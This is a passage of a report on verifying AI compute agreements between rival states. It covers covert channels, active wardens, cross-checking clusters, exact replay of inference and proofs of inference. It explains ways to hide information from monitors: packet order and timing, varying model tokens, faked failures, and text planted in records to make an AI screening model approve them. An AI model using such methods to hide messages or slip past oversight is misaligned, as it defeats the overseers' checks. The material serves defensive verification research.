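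A newer signature scheme is not automatically safer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakens HAWK, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no systems in use. The post-quantum standards also allow randomness in signatures, so the tap would still have to sign rarely to limit leaks. One of these standards, SLH-DSA, relies only on hash functions, which the tap needs anyway. Its signatures are slow to produce and can be as large as 50 kilobytes, but a tap that signed once a minute could easily handle them.

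## What can escape a check of every output bit, and how is it closed off?

Some parts of a message have no single correct value, so a state cannot check them by recomputing them, as it can with a hash. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories faced this problem in the 1970s while working out how to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests. Each side would place seismic stations on the other's soil to detect underground explosions. The monitoring state wanted every message from its station to carry proof that the host had not altered it. The host wanted to read every message to be sure that the station reported only earth tremors.

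Encryption with a single shared key could not fully satisfy both. As Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, explained in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (1985), a host that received the key in advance could forge messages, while one that received it afterwards had to let each message out before reading it. Public-key cryptography seemed to solve this. The station would encrypt with a secret key, and the host would hold a second key that could only decrypt, so it could read every message but forge none. In Simmons's example, each message contains 48 bits of data followed by 16 zeros. An encrypted message made up without the secret key would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of decrypting to one with the zeros in place.

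Simmons found that this arrangement had a flaw. One message could have several valid encrypted forms, and the station's choice among them could carry hidden information. The host would decrypt the message and find exactly what it expected. Simmons called this a subliminal channel and showed that detecting it could be as hard as breaking the cipher. Digital signatures left even more room for hidden information. In the two signature schemes he examined, about a third of the transmitted bits served neither as the message nor as proof of who sent it.

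The discovery came out of a proposal the United States was considering in 1978, which would have let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them, according to Simmons's *The history of subliminal channels* (1998). The Soviet Union would have needed signed messages that the Americans could not forge. But information hidden in a signature could have revealed a missile's location, since ten bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000. The NSA accepted that signatures could hide information in theory but thought this would be easy to prevent in practice, according to the blog post *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018). Ten years later, cryptographers still described the problem as unsolved. The early channels carried only a couple of bits, but by 1998 the most popular signature schemes could hide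 a couple of hundred.

### Where information can hide

The same weakness exists wherever a checker cannot predict the data it will see, because a message can be hidden in that data. Such a hidden route is called a covert channel. An AI agreement has to guard against leaks from B's tap, but B also has to stop A from communicating secretly with its own data centre, which could hide the results of a forbidden workload in innocent-looking traffic. Cankaya and colleagues compare this second task to guarding against an insider.

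Each kind of unpredictability needs its own defence:

| What the checker cannot predict | Defence |
|---|---|
| Padding and unused fields in a packet | Fix the format, for example by setting them to zero |
| Random numbers inside a signature | Use a scheme with one valid signature per message, or sign rarely |
| Fields that must be random for security | Have both states choose the value jointly |
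| Gaps between packets | Hold the packets and release them in batches on a fixed schedule |
| Order of packets | Sort them by an agreed rule |
| Colour, polarisation and phase of the light | Convert the light to an electrical signal and back |

Forbidding the signer to use random numbers does not ensure that each message has only one valid signature. In Ed25519, a common scheme, the signer is supposed to calculate a number from the message and the secret key instead of choosing it at random. But nobody without the key can check this, and a signature made with a different number would still be valid. RSA with a fixed format allows only one valid signature for each message, though it may be among the methods affected by the weaknesses announced in December 2026.

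Re-timing prevents the gaps between packets from carrying hidden information. A device collects packets for, say, 10 milliseconds and then sends them all at full speed. Users would hardly notice the delay, because an AI model takes around 30 milliseconds to produce each token. But the number of packets in a batch can still vary. On a 100-gigabit link, a batch could hold up to 625,000 small packets, so the count could carry about 19 bits per batch (log₂ 625,000), or 1,900 bits a second. Cankaya and colleagues would therefore fix the number of packets that each connection sends per batch. Quiet connections would presumably need dummy packets, which would use some of the link's capacity.

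A could hide much more data in the order of packets. Ten packets from ten different users can leave in 3.6 million orders, enough to carry almost 22 bits. Most research on covert channels considers a single connection, but A controls every connection out of its data centre. In the version that Cankaya first described, the device released packets in their original order. By April 2026 the team had recognised order as the larger danger and proposed sorting the connections by an agreed rule. A could then vary little except the times at which connections open and close.

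A rigged laser could also hide data in the light itself, by varying its colour, polarisation or phase in ways that an ordinary receiver ignores. The defence is to turn the light into an electrical signal, keep only the ones and zeros, and send them on with a new laser. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) suggests that the verifier control this conversion, so that no light produced by the prover leaves the monitored area. The transceivers that do this cost hundreds of dollars each. A self-contained group of machines that answers users' questions would need only a handful. A group used for training might need hundreds, which would cost several percent of the price of the servers.

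The new laser could leak information too, so it matters who owns it. A sensible rule is that the state that fears the leak should own the last laser on the link. That state is B for A's outgoing traffic and A for the link that carries hashes to B, where Cankaya and colleagues place a re-timer controlled by A.

### The active warden

Simmons illustrated the subliminal channel with two prisoners who may exchange messages only if a warden can read them. An active warden also changes the messages to remove anything hidden. Postal censors did this in the Second World War by moving the hands of watches sent by post and rewording telegrams. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the reply was "is father dead or deceased?" Rewriting can damage an honest message, so it works best where the exact wording does not matter.

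Network packets have many such parts. A computer that opens a connection picks a temporary port number, typically one of about 28,000. An active warden replaces it with its own number and records both so it can deliver the reply to the right place. A connection that uses TCP, the internet's main protocol for reliable delivery, also starts counting its data from a random number. If the data centre starts at 1,000 and the warden changes this to 5,000, the warden must add 4,000 to every later count on the way out and subtract 4,000 from every acknowledgement on the way in. Each connection takes up about 200 bytes of the warden's memory.

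The warden cannot set these numbers to zero, because an attacker who could predict them might hijack the connection. It has to fill them with random values, and both sides have to trust that the values really are random. If A supplies the warden, it could fill the fields with a message from the data centre instead. If B supplies it, B has a device handling A's unencrypted traffic that could leak secrets through the same fields. Cankaya's April research note warns that a naive design would give one side or the other a channel of its own. Adding a second warden to check the first raises the same problem, because the second would also have to be trusted.

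This problem does not arise with existing wardens because one party owns and trusts them. Xing, Kang and Chen built one from a programmable network switch in 2020. Cankaya and colleagues cite it as evidence that wardens can handle 100 gigabits a second and track 200,000 connections at once, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

Simmons had already proposed a way out of the regress during the Cold War. His 1988 paper, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, suggested chaining together two or more authentication systems, each supplied by a different party. Each party would need to trust only its own part, and nobody could forge a message undetected unless all the parties colluded. Simmons called this a complete technical solution, but he assumed the measuring system existed and worked, and considered only tampering with its data.

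In *Subliminalfree Authentication and Signature*, Desmedt (1988) proposed that the host country could act as an active warden for messages from a treaty observation post. He added that one of his methods would also work with two wardens who did not trust each other.

### The border patrol device

Cankaya and colleagues apply this principle to a data centre. They first called their design the border patrol device and later renamed it the Secure Gateway Device. It combines a warden with the tap that hashes the traffic. It sits just inside the point where A removes the encryption from incoming traffic, so it normally handles readable data. When an AI model's reply leaves the data centre, the following happens:

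1. A's processor and B's processor have already produced a queue of random numbers together.
2. Optical splitters give both processors a copy of the packets before they enter the warden.
3. The warden sets some fields to fixed values and fills the others with the next numbers in the queue.
4. It holds the packets briefly, then releases them on schedule and in the agreed order.
5. Both processors receive a copy of the result and compare it with what the warden should have sent.
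6. A separate chip hashes the contents of the packets and sends the hashes to B through A's re-timer.

Neither state has to trust the warden, because both processors have its input, rules and random numbers and can predict every bit of its output. If the warden changed its output to help A send a hidden message, B's processor would detect the wrong value. A's processor would likewise detect a change that leaked secrets to B. No further device is needed to check the warden, since each state relies on its own processor to protect its interests.

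However, the arrangement puts another of B's processors in A's building. This processor has to read A's traffic to check the warden, so A must guard the processor's exits as carefully as the tap's. The two processors also compare only bits, so they would miss a message hidden in the timing or the light unless someone converts the signal again after it leaves the warden.

### A coin flip between rivals

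The random numbers in the queue must be ones that neither state can choose or predict. Suppose the device needs a four-bit number:

1. A's processor picks 1011 and B's picks 0110, and both keep their numbers secret.
2. Each sends the other a hash of its number as a commitment.
3. Once both have the commitments, they reveal the numbers and check them against the hashes.
4. They combine the numbers with an operation called XOR, which gives 1 wherever the two digits differ and 0 wherever they match.

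1011 XOR 0110 = 1101

The warden uses 1101. This result is truly random if either side's number is, whatever the other side picked, so only one side has to be honest. Without the commitments, the side that went second could choose the outcome. For example, if B had seen A's 1011 and wanted 0000, it could have answered 1011.

Each side must mix a long random number into its commitment, since a four-bit number is easy to guess from its hash. Each commitment should also include its sender's name. Otherwise B could copy A's commitment, wait for A to reveal its number and then reveal the same number, which would always give 0000.

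The state that reveals last still has an advantage. If A goes first, B can calculate 1101 before A can, and may then refuse to reveal its own number. Suppose B wants the first digit to be 1, which has a 50% chance of happening on one flip. If the states started again after each refusal, B could raise its chance to 75% by refusing once if needed, and to more than 99.9% by refusing up to ten times. Cankaya and colleagues do not discuss refusals, but a working device would need a rule for them.

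The simplest rule is never to start again. B has already committed to 0110, so the device can wait until B reveals it. The processors make the numbers in bulk before the warden needs them, so a short delay would not interrupt traffic. But if B never revealed its number, the queue of numbers would run out and A's data centre would lose its connection. B should not be able to do that at will, so the agreement would need a large reserve of numbers and a penalty for repeated refusals.

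A refusal also conveys a little information. In Desmedt's protocol, the warden halts the exchange if it finds an error, so the sender can convey one bit by deliberately causing a halt. Desmedt noticed this but did not count it as a subliminal channel, because the warden sees the halt and can act on it. The same reasoning applies here, provided that the two states record refusals and investigate if there are too many.

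### Reverse firewalls

Cryptographers have since developed a related idea called a reverse firewall, which protects the owner of a computer that someone may have tampered with. It sits on the outgoing link and adds fresh randomness to each cryptographic message while keeping the message valid. This erases whatever the computer may have hidden in its random choices. The firewall holds no secret keys, so even a compromised one cannot forge messages.

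This division of trust would suit the signatures from B's tap. A would own the firewall and would know that no choice made by the tap remained in the signatures. B could still check that each signature was genuine. The firewall would replace the random part of each signature instead of checking it, so unlike the border patrol device, it would not need a processor from each side to predict its output.

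Desmedt's signature scheme works similarly. The signer commits to a random number, the warden sends back another, and the signer has to use the product of the two. The warden then checks that it did. Each signature in effect includes a joint coin flip. A dishonest signer could still hide something in its public key, but only once, since the key stays the same.

Both methods depend on special mathematics. Most standard signature schemes do not let an outsider refresh a signature, and a reverse firewall cannot clean ordinary text or the timing of packets. Desmedt considered his signature scheme less practical than a second method he proposed, for authenticating messages. But that method requires the receiver to send random questions to the sender, which B could not do over a one-way link from the tap. For a tap that signs once a minute, the leak is small enough that a reverse firewall is probably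 not worth the trouble. The border patrol device is better suited to the traffic itself.

### How far has anyone tested this?

When Cankaya and colleagues called for a hardware demonstration in April 2026, the device had been tested only in the Python simulation. A simulation can show that the rules for rewriting packets and flipping coins work together, but not what information real lasers and clocks would leak. The team proposes a small demonstration with one AI server, one device built from FPGAs and one verification server, followed by attacks from specialists in computer and physical security. The attacks would be the more informative part, since most of the components already exist.

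The design also protects only outgoing traffic well. The warden can clean the headers of incoming packets, but it does not change their contents. Users' questions, documents and pictures are so varied that A could hide instructions in them, and rewriting them might spoil the answers. A warden could perhaps add faint noise to pictures or rephrase questions, but Cankaya and colleagues leave this to future work. A could therefore still start a hidden workload from outside. The device is meant to stop the results from getting out, but some valuable results are very short, such as whether an experiment worked.

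Even outgoing traffic would not be completely clean. Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much could still pass through a data centre with 200,000 AI chips:

| Remaining route | Estimated capacity | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Small variations in the AI model's answers | About 40 megabits a second | Every chip at full capacity and every answer under A's control |
| Opening and closing connections | No figure | Re-timing and sorting work as planned |
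| Faked hardware failures | About 1 kilobit a day | 96 failures a day, at 13 bits each |

These figures are calculated and have not yet been measured on a working device. The failure rate, for instance, comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model, because the team found no comparable data for chips that serve users. If A faked failures to send a message, B could look for suspicious patterns in the records, and the warden could add false failures of its own to mask the message. Hidden radios and signals in power lines must be blocked separately, with physical shielding.

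The AI model's answers are by far the largest route for hidden information. Chips round numbers as they calculate, so the result depends slightly on the order in which they add them. If B checks an answer by running the model again, it may get a few different tokens, so it has to tolerate small differences. A could hide information within that tolerance. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that A could hide about 0.1 bits per token, based on tests that Rinberg and others ran on one model. At 2,000 tokens a second from each of 200,000 chips, this gives 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte AI model in under three days. If A controlled only 1% of the answers, the same transfer would take about 230 days.

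The warden could remove some of this room by choosing the tokens itself. The data centre would send it about 50 likely candidates for the next token, and the warden would add enough noise to mask the rounding differences, then pick one. The team expects this to add only microseconds per token.

A more thorough remedy is to make the calculations exactly repeatable, so that B no longer has to tolerate any differences. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released software that produces the same result no matter how the system groups users' requests, reportedly with little loss of speed. To repeat A's calculations this way, B would need a full record of how A ran the model, including the software versions and random seeds. It would also need either chips identical to A's or software that exactly reproduces those chips' rounding.

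## Can processors from rival states check each other's results?

The hashes from B's tap prevent A from secretly altering its records of what its data centre sent and received, but someone still has to check a sample of those records to see whether A kept the rules. B will not trust A's computers to do this, and A will not give B the records. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya proposes that computers from both states examine the same records in a sealed room inside A's data centre, and that a result leaves the room only if the computers agree.

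### Inside the evaluation environment

Cankaya recommends at least three small clusters of computers: one that A trusts, one that B trusts and one from a third party. Each has its own air gap, meaning that no network connects it to the outside world. A check of one record goes as follows:

1. B sends in the hashes it wants to check over a one-way link.
2. A supplies the matching data, a list of what the data contain and the settings needed to repeat the calculation.
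3. Optical splitters give every cluster the same inputs.
4. Each cluster hashes the data and compares the results with B's hashes.
5. Each cluster repeats the AI calculation to see whether it produces the recorded reply.
6. Each cluster screens the record against the rules, for example by checking whether the model is on an agreed list.
7. The clusters compare verdicts, and both states receive the result if the verdicts match.

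If A has complied, the result might contain only the hashes B asked about. If A has not, the result could identify the hashes of the suspicious data.

If A cannot produce data that match a hash, it fails the check outright. If the repeated calculation gives a different reply, the cause could be a technical fault, wrong settings or a false claim, so the states have to investigate.

The whole environment might fit in three server racks, so the states can guard it much more closely than a data centre. They would need to, because B's computers handle A's model weights and customer data there in readable form. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter, and has not settled how to supply the room with power or feed in data safely. Building small clusters that both sides could secure was still an open challenge in 2025, according to Baker and colleagues.

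### What agreement and disagreement show

A verdict can leave the room only if both clusters return it, so each state relies mainly on its own cluster. B's cluster can block a false "compliant" verdict, and A's can block a false accusation. As with the tap's hashes, the comparison also exposes anything B's cluster adds to its output. Neither state has to trust the other's chips as long as the two clusters do not produce the same wrong answer.

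However, A's cluster gives B no extra protection against A, because A could have rigged it. The third party's cluster does give B extra protection, and so would a second cluster that B builds from different parts. B's protection therefore depends more on who controls the clusters than on how many of them agree.

When two clusters disagree, at least one is wrong, but the mismatch does not show which. B may be sure its own cluster is right and still be unable to convince anyone else. With three clusters, if two agree, the other becomes the suspect, but the two that agree could share a fault, or one state could have bribed the third party.

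A state can also cause a disagreement on purpose. If a record shows a violation, A's cluster could return "compliant" to block the verdict, and B would learn only that the clusters disagreed. B's cluster could use disagreements to leak secrets. If it returned a wrong result for one of 10,000 checks in a day, its choice of check could carry about 13 bits of information. The two states have to account for this when they agree on a limit on faults.

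If the calculation is exactly repeatable, the clusters can find where it went wrong. Each cluster hashes its intermediate results, and the clusters compare the hashes from the halfway point. If these match, the first error is in the second half. If not, it is in the first half. Repeating this within the half that contains the error finds the first faulty step among a million in 20 rounds, and that step may be simple enough to check on a very basic chip. Computer scientists call this refereed delegation. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) points out that the method requires repeatable calculations and an honest party that has the model weights. The method can show which cluster made the error, but not whether the error was deliberate.

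### Repeating an AI calculation exactly

Rounding is the main obstacle to an exact replay. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, rounding removes each small number and the total is 1.00. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.008 and then a total of 1.01.

AI chips split long sums into parts. The order in which they add the parts depends on the chip, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together. A different order can change the result, usually by a tiny amount. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports a difference of about 0.0000002 when two common types of processor, x86 and ARM, ran the same text-encoding software. But if a small difference changes one token of a reply, every later token may change too.

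One response is to tolerate small differences. *TOPLOC* compares compact fingerprints of a model's internal values and works across different types of AI chip. In its tests, it detected every altered model, prompt and number format. But any tolerance lets A hide some information in its replies.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, showed that most of the variation is predictable. The prover has to record five things:

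- the type of chip
- the exact model weights, in the number format used
- how the model was divided among chips
- the versions of all software
- the batch size at each step

When these were fixed, repeated runs matched to the last bit, even on different cards rented from two cloud companies. Only the batch size changes while a model is answering users, so the only extra record needed is the batch size at each step. The only real randomness came from software that adds partial results in whatever order they finish. In these tests it affected only some models with compressed weights, and changing a setting removed it for one of them.

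The contents of the other requests in a batch made no difference in Cankaya's tests, but *Signed but Steerable* reports differences of up to 0.03 with a form of compression that sets its scale from the whole batch. For systems that use such compression, A would have to record entire batches.

B can repeat the work without A's chips. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces how four Nvidia chips round numbers. In one test on a model with four billion parameters, it matched all 71 million intermediate values from the part of the model that relates words to each other. Each state could therefore use processors it made at home to check work done on Nvidia chips, if it can make ones that are fast enough.

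Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 replies a day from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would take about three server processors. A pessimistic case, with ten times as many replies and much longer texts, would take about 275. Imitating Nvidia's rounding would multiply both figures by at least ten, to 30 and 2,750 or more. Cankaya's conclusion that "tens to hundreds" would be enough is therefore too optimistic for the pessimistic case, but even 2,750 processors are affordable compared with 100,000 AI chips.

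The program covers only Nvidia chips and does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Most leading models are of this type. Cankaya expects the extension to be straightforward. Training is harder to check because it more often adds numbers in an unpredictable order, although developers already prefer repeatable methods for large training runs.

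Rounding can also expose hidden work. If A reports a batch of 20 requests but secretly ran 24, the last digits of the results may differ from those B calculates for 20. They don't always differ, since some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and batch size made no difference when models processed prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. Software such as DeepSeek's, which gives the same result for any batch size, removes this evidence. The states would have to choose between easier replay and a better chance of noticing undeclared requests.

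### A small controller and a fast accelerator

Ordinary processors may be too slow for some checks. B could instead run these on a fast AI accelerator it does not trust, perhaps the same Nvidia model as A's, controlled by a small trusted computer. Cankaya first used a separate tap to control the accelerator, then decided that B's trusted computer could do so.

Suppose A claims that an approved model wrote a certain reply. A supplies the prompt, the reply and a hash of the numbers in the model's last layer. The controller gives the accelerator the model, prompt and reply, but withholds the hash. The accelerator runs the model and returns the last-layer numbers. The controller hashes these numbers and compares the result with A's hash. If the accelerator were given the claimed numbers, a rigged one could send them back without running the model.

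Withholding the claim works only if the accelerator cannot get it some other way. A supplies the inputs, so if it has also rigged the accelerator, it could hide the expected numbers, or instructions for producing them, in unused parts of the data. To prevent this, the controller should pass on only what the calculation needs, in a fixed format.

It could also check the accelerator's arithmetic, which takes far less work than repeating it. AI models spend most of their time multiplying tables of weights by lists of numbers. Suppose the rows of the table are (2, 1) and (0, 3) and the input is (4, 5). The correct result is (13, 15). In a method known as Freivalds' check, the controller secretly picks two multipliers, say 3 and 2, and combines the rows in advance:

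3 × (2, 1) + 2 × (0, 3) = (6, 9)

It then makes sure that two sums are equal:

6 × 4 + 9 × 5 = 69 and 3 × 13 + 2 × 15 = 69

If the accelerator had returned (13, 16), the second sum would have been 71. For a table with 10,000 rows and columns, the check takes 20,000 multiplications instead of 100 million. If the controller picks its multipliers from two billion possible values and uses suitable integer arithmetic, a wrong answer has about a one in two billion chance of passing. The method does not work directly on rounded results.

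*Maverick* (2026) applies similar checks to large language models. A weak computer checks a fast server running Meta's Llama 4. The model's weights take up about 400 gigabytes, but the weak computer stores only 3.3 gigabytes. The server does no work beyond running the model.

*Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) proposed a more general version for untrusted factories. An advanced factory that the buyer does not trust makes a fast chip, which calculates an answer and a proof that the answer is correct. An older, trusted factory makes a slow chip that checks the proof. The slow chip sends the fast chip a series of random challenges, which reduce a claim about the whole calculation to one small enough to check directly. The pair is worthwhile only if it outperforms the trusted chip working alone, which it did only for certain kinds of calculation. In *A Touch of Evil* (2017),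 Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues object that such systems add computing work and do not protect secrets. In the evaluation environment, the air gap has to protect them.

The controller can be fairly simple. Cankaya's working draft cites TrustGuard, a prototype that uses only 3,543 lines of hardware code to check an untrusted processor's work before releasing any output. States may soon be able to verify larger controllers. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

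### Shared flaws

Mavroudis and colleagues built a device called Myst from 120 smart-card chips, on the assumption that an attacker cannot compromise every supplier. Each chip in a group creates its own share of a secret key, and the group decrypts or signs data together without assembling the whole key. An attacker has to compromise every chip in the group to steal the key.

The protection adds little delay. Decryption took about 119 milliseconds, and using up to ten chips instead of one added less than 1%. Signing took about 517 milliseconds whatever the size of the group. Creating a key took about 90 milliseconds longer for each added chip, because the chips first exchange commitments, as in the coin flip between A and B. With all its chips working in groups of three, Myst could perform 315 decryptions or 77 signatures per second. One malicious chip can stop its group from working, just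 as one cluster can block a verdict in the evaluation environment.

If each of k chips has an independent probability q of being compromised, the probability that at least one is sound is:

1 − q^k

If q is 10%, a group of three chips fails only 0.1% of the time. But if there is also a 1% chance of a flaw that affects every chip, the risk of failure is about 1.1% with three chips and still about 1% with ten. Mavroudis and colleagues acknowledge that if one firm designed all the chips, Myst protects only against dishonest factories, and that faulty code on every chip would defeat it.

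The most serious objection to cross-checking between rivals is that their clusters may share the same flaws. They may use the same design tools, operating systems or chip designs, and they have to apply the same screening rules to reach the same verdict. If an AI model does the screening, A could hide text in a record that makes the model approve it. Every cluster would then make the same mistake, and comparing their results wouldn't reveal it. A bug in a shared program for unpacking network traffic could be just as damaging, because A supplies the traffic.

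Each state can write its own unpacking software from a common specification. Using different AI models for screening would also help, but the models would sometimes disagree about borderline cases even if nobody had tampered with them. Cankaya suggests rescreening old records with newer software, so that a cheating state would have to evade programs that did not exist at the time. This is a good reason to store the records for longer, although rescreening would catch a violation late.

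Myst's approach would also suit the tap's signing key. If a chip from each state held a share of the key, neither chip could forge a signature alone, so A would no longer have to worry that B had kept a copy. However, Myst uses elliptic curves, which the weaknesses announced in December 2026 may affect.

Dividing up a whole AI calculation this way would keep A's data from B's cluster, but it takes much more computing. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes a version that, for a model with seven billion parameters, was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge proof then available, though with weaker guarantees.

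### Can A prove its results instead?

B would not need computers in the building if A could prove its results. For each record B picks, A would produce a zero-knowledge proof that an agreed model turned the recorded prompt into the recorded reply. B would check the proof in its own country without seeing the model or the text. Flaws in A's chips would matter much less, because a wrong calculation should not produce a valid proof.

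The obstacle has been the computing time needed to produce proofs. In the working draft, Cankaya bases an estimate on zkLLM, a 2024 system that took about 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, one chip could make about 108 proofs a day. The table applies this rate to a data centre with 200,000 AI chips.

| Proofs a day | Cheating above this share ruled out with 95% confidence | Chips needed, 13-billion-parameter model | Chips needed, model 100 times larger |
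|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 2.7% | 1 | 10 |
| 1,100 | 0.28% | 10 | 100 |
| 11,000 | 0.028% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 108,000 | 0.0028% | 1,000 | 10,000 |

For the smaller model, 100 chips are only 0.05% of the data centre. But Cankaya assumes 17 billion requests a day, and 0.028% of that is nearly five million. If A ran 100,000 forbidden requests a day, B's chance of sampling at least one would be only 6% on any given day but would rise to about 85% over a month.

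The last column is optimistic because it assumes that the computation needed for a proof grows with the square root of the model's size, as it did for zkLLM up to 13 billion parameters. That trend cannot continue indefinitely, because the system has to process every weight. If the computation instead grew in proportion to size, 11,000 daily proofs for the larger model would take 10,000 chips, or 5% of the data centre.

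Two systems published in November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic's FlashProve proves results from a version of Llama 4 that has 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions checking compliance with rules on the pace of AI development as a possible use. The other system, Sable, comes from Solberg, who also describes FlashProve in detail.

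| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the model | 13 billion | 400 billion | 32 billion |
| Tokens per proof | 2,048 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Time on one chip | 803 seconds | About 9 seconds each, in batches of 24 | 92.5 seconds |
| Hides the model's weights | Yes | Yes | No |

The systems ran on different chips, so the times are only roughly comparable. *Maverick* reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to make a single proof outside a batch. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times compared with running the model. By default, each proof covers only the next token after a stretch of text. FlashProve does not check the random choices that models usually make between likely tokens, and it accepts a shortened reply as complete.

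Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices. At its speed, 12 chips could make 11,000 proofs a day. Cankaya allowed 100 chips for the same number of proofs, on a model less than half the size. But each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model, which at this rate would take less than two days. Sable is therefore suitable only for models whose weights are already public, and those are not the models A most needs to protect.

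Both systems also prove the calculations of a version of the model that uses whole numbers. That version's most likely next token matched the ordinary model's 86.3% of the time in Sable and 91% to 93% of the time in FlashProve. A would have to either serve the whole-number version to all its users or find a way to prove the rounding its chips do, which Cankaya calls an open and intricate problem. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to prove complete replies from vLLM, a common program for running language models.

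Some proofs need much less computation, but they rest on less certain assumptions. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to a calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove one for a model with seven billion parameters. The method assumes that different models produce distinguishable internal values, and a rival state would have a strong reason to look for exceptions.

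A proof must also connect the reply to the tap's hash. This should take little computation if the tap uses a suitable hash function. At the speed Solberg reports for one such function, BLAKE3, the main calculation for a slice of 100 small packets would take about a millisecond. FlashProve and Sable rely on hash functions, so they are probably safer from the newly found weaknesses than zkLLM, which uses elliptic curves.

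It is harder to prove that a reply followed the rules. If an AI model does the screening, A also has to prove that model's calculation, and a trick hidden in the text would fool the model just as it would in the evaluation environment. Compliance with rules about training is even harder to prove. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tests only the finished model, so the computation needed for a proof doesn't grow with the length of training, but the test cannot show what data or how much computing power went into the model. To check those rules, B would still need to see the training records replayed in an evaluation environment.

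## Where in a data centre does passive observation work, and where does it fail?

Passive observation requires optical fibre, because a splitter cannot copy the signal in a copper cable. At data-centre speeds, copying a signal from copper requires an active chip, and at least one state may distrust the chip's maker. Data centres use copper for links of up to about three to five metres, where it is cheaper, and fibre for longer ones. B can therefore monitor traffic between racks without a chip that both states trust, but usually not traffic inside them.

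In the April 2026 research note, Cankaya compares three places for a tap:

| Place | What crosses it | Estimated cost of taps, as a share of the facility |
|---|---|---|
| Links to the outside world | Users' requests, the model's replies, remote administration | About 0.01%, even with 100 times the expected traffic |
| Storage network | Model weights, training data, saved copies of models in training | 0.3–0.5% |
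| Fibre links between accelerators | Intermediate results of the calculations | 0.2–1.5% |

These estimates cover materials only. They leave out the guards, cameras and barriers needed to stop A from running a cable around the taps.

### The links to the outside world

The estimate for the outside links starts with a unit of 256 Nvidia H100 chips in 32 servers. DeepSeek has published how fast its own servers run, and at that rate 26 servers writing replies would produce about 385,000 tokens a second. (The other six would read users' prompts.) Each token usually leaves in a separate message with many labels attached. A message containing only the word "Hello" takes up 228 characters, so Cankaya allows 250 bytes per token:

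385,000 × 250 bytes ≈ 96 million bytes a second ≈ 0.77 gigabits a second

An ordinary network card can handle ten gigabits a second. A data centre with 200,000 chips has almost 800 units and would send about 600 gigabits a second. To be safe, Cankaya multiplies this by 100, to 60 terabits a second. The taps would then need about 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, or $885,000 in all. xAI spent about $9.3 billion on Colossus 1, a data centre of this size.

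The most important assumption is that replies to users make up most of the traffic. Cankaya had no data on the traffic that crosses the edge of an AI data centre, and describes the 600 gigabits as a minimum for one that is busy serving users. A company that copies models and training data between sites could send far more.

Extra traffic would barely affect the cost of the taps, but it could make A's records very expensive. The earlier estimate of €22.5 million for a year's storage for 100,000 chips assumed only the expected traffic. Storing 100 times as much would cost over €2 billion, roughly half the price of the data centre. The two states would probably need a rule that lets A store each file once, however often A sends it.

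A tap that re-times traffic can also cut off the chips behind it if it fails, because it sits directly on the cable. At $2 per million tokens, the 256-chip unit earns about $67,000 a day, so A will want a backup link, which will need a tap too.

A hidden workload has to receive instructions and send back results, so B would need only the outside taps if no information could get past them. Whether those taps are enough therefore depends on how much information A could hide in permitted traffic. Cankaya considers a data centre with 100,000 chips that produces 100 million tokens a second. To smuggle out a thousandth of that output, A would have to hide 1.6 to 3.2 megabits a second in the permitted traffic.

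Cankaya guessed in April that good taps would leave A only about 100 bits a second, which is far too little. But in June, Cankaya and colleagues gave a worst case of 40 megabits a second for a data centre twice as large. That is more than enough, because it includes what A could hide in the model's answers. Until exact replay is routine, B has good reason to want taps further inside.

### The storage network

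A tap on the storage network records which models A loads, which datasets it reads and when it saves a model in training. The tap could reveal that A is using a model it hasn't declared, but not that A is using a declared model for an undeclared purpose.

Storage traffic comes in bursts. DeepSeek's file system peaks at about 40 gigabytes a second but averages only three. In the 256-chip unit, the storage links together could carry 25.6 terabits a second. Cankaya assumes that A uses 6% of this capacity on average, and sizes the hashing equipment for twice that, about three terabits a second. Several units would share the equipment, and A would have to avoid running all its storage links at full speed at once.

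The parts would cost $35,000 to $60,000 for a unit worth about $12 million, which gives the 0.3–0.5% in the table. If none of the existing fibre is suitable, new transceivers would add about $40,000 and bring the total to 0.6–0.8%. An appendix to the research note gives 0.6–0.75% before adding the transceivers, but its list of parts adds up to less.

The trust arrangement is the same as at the outside links, and A mostly keeps the files it needs for recomputing the hashes anyway.

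### The network between accelerators

When many chips train a model together, they constantly exchange gradients, the numbers that determine how to adjust the model. When chips work together to answer users, they exchange intermediate results. Both kinds of data are almost unique to the calculation that produced them, so a tap on the links between chips could provide direct evidence of hidden training.

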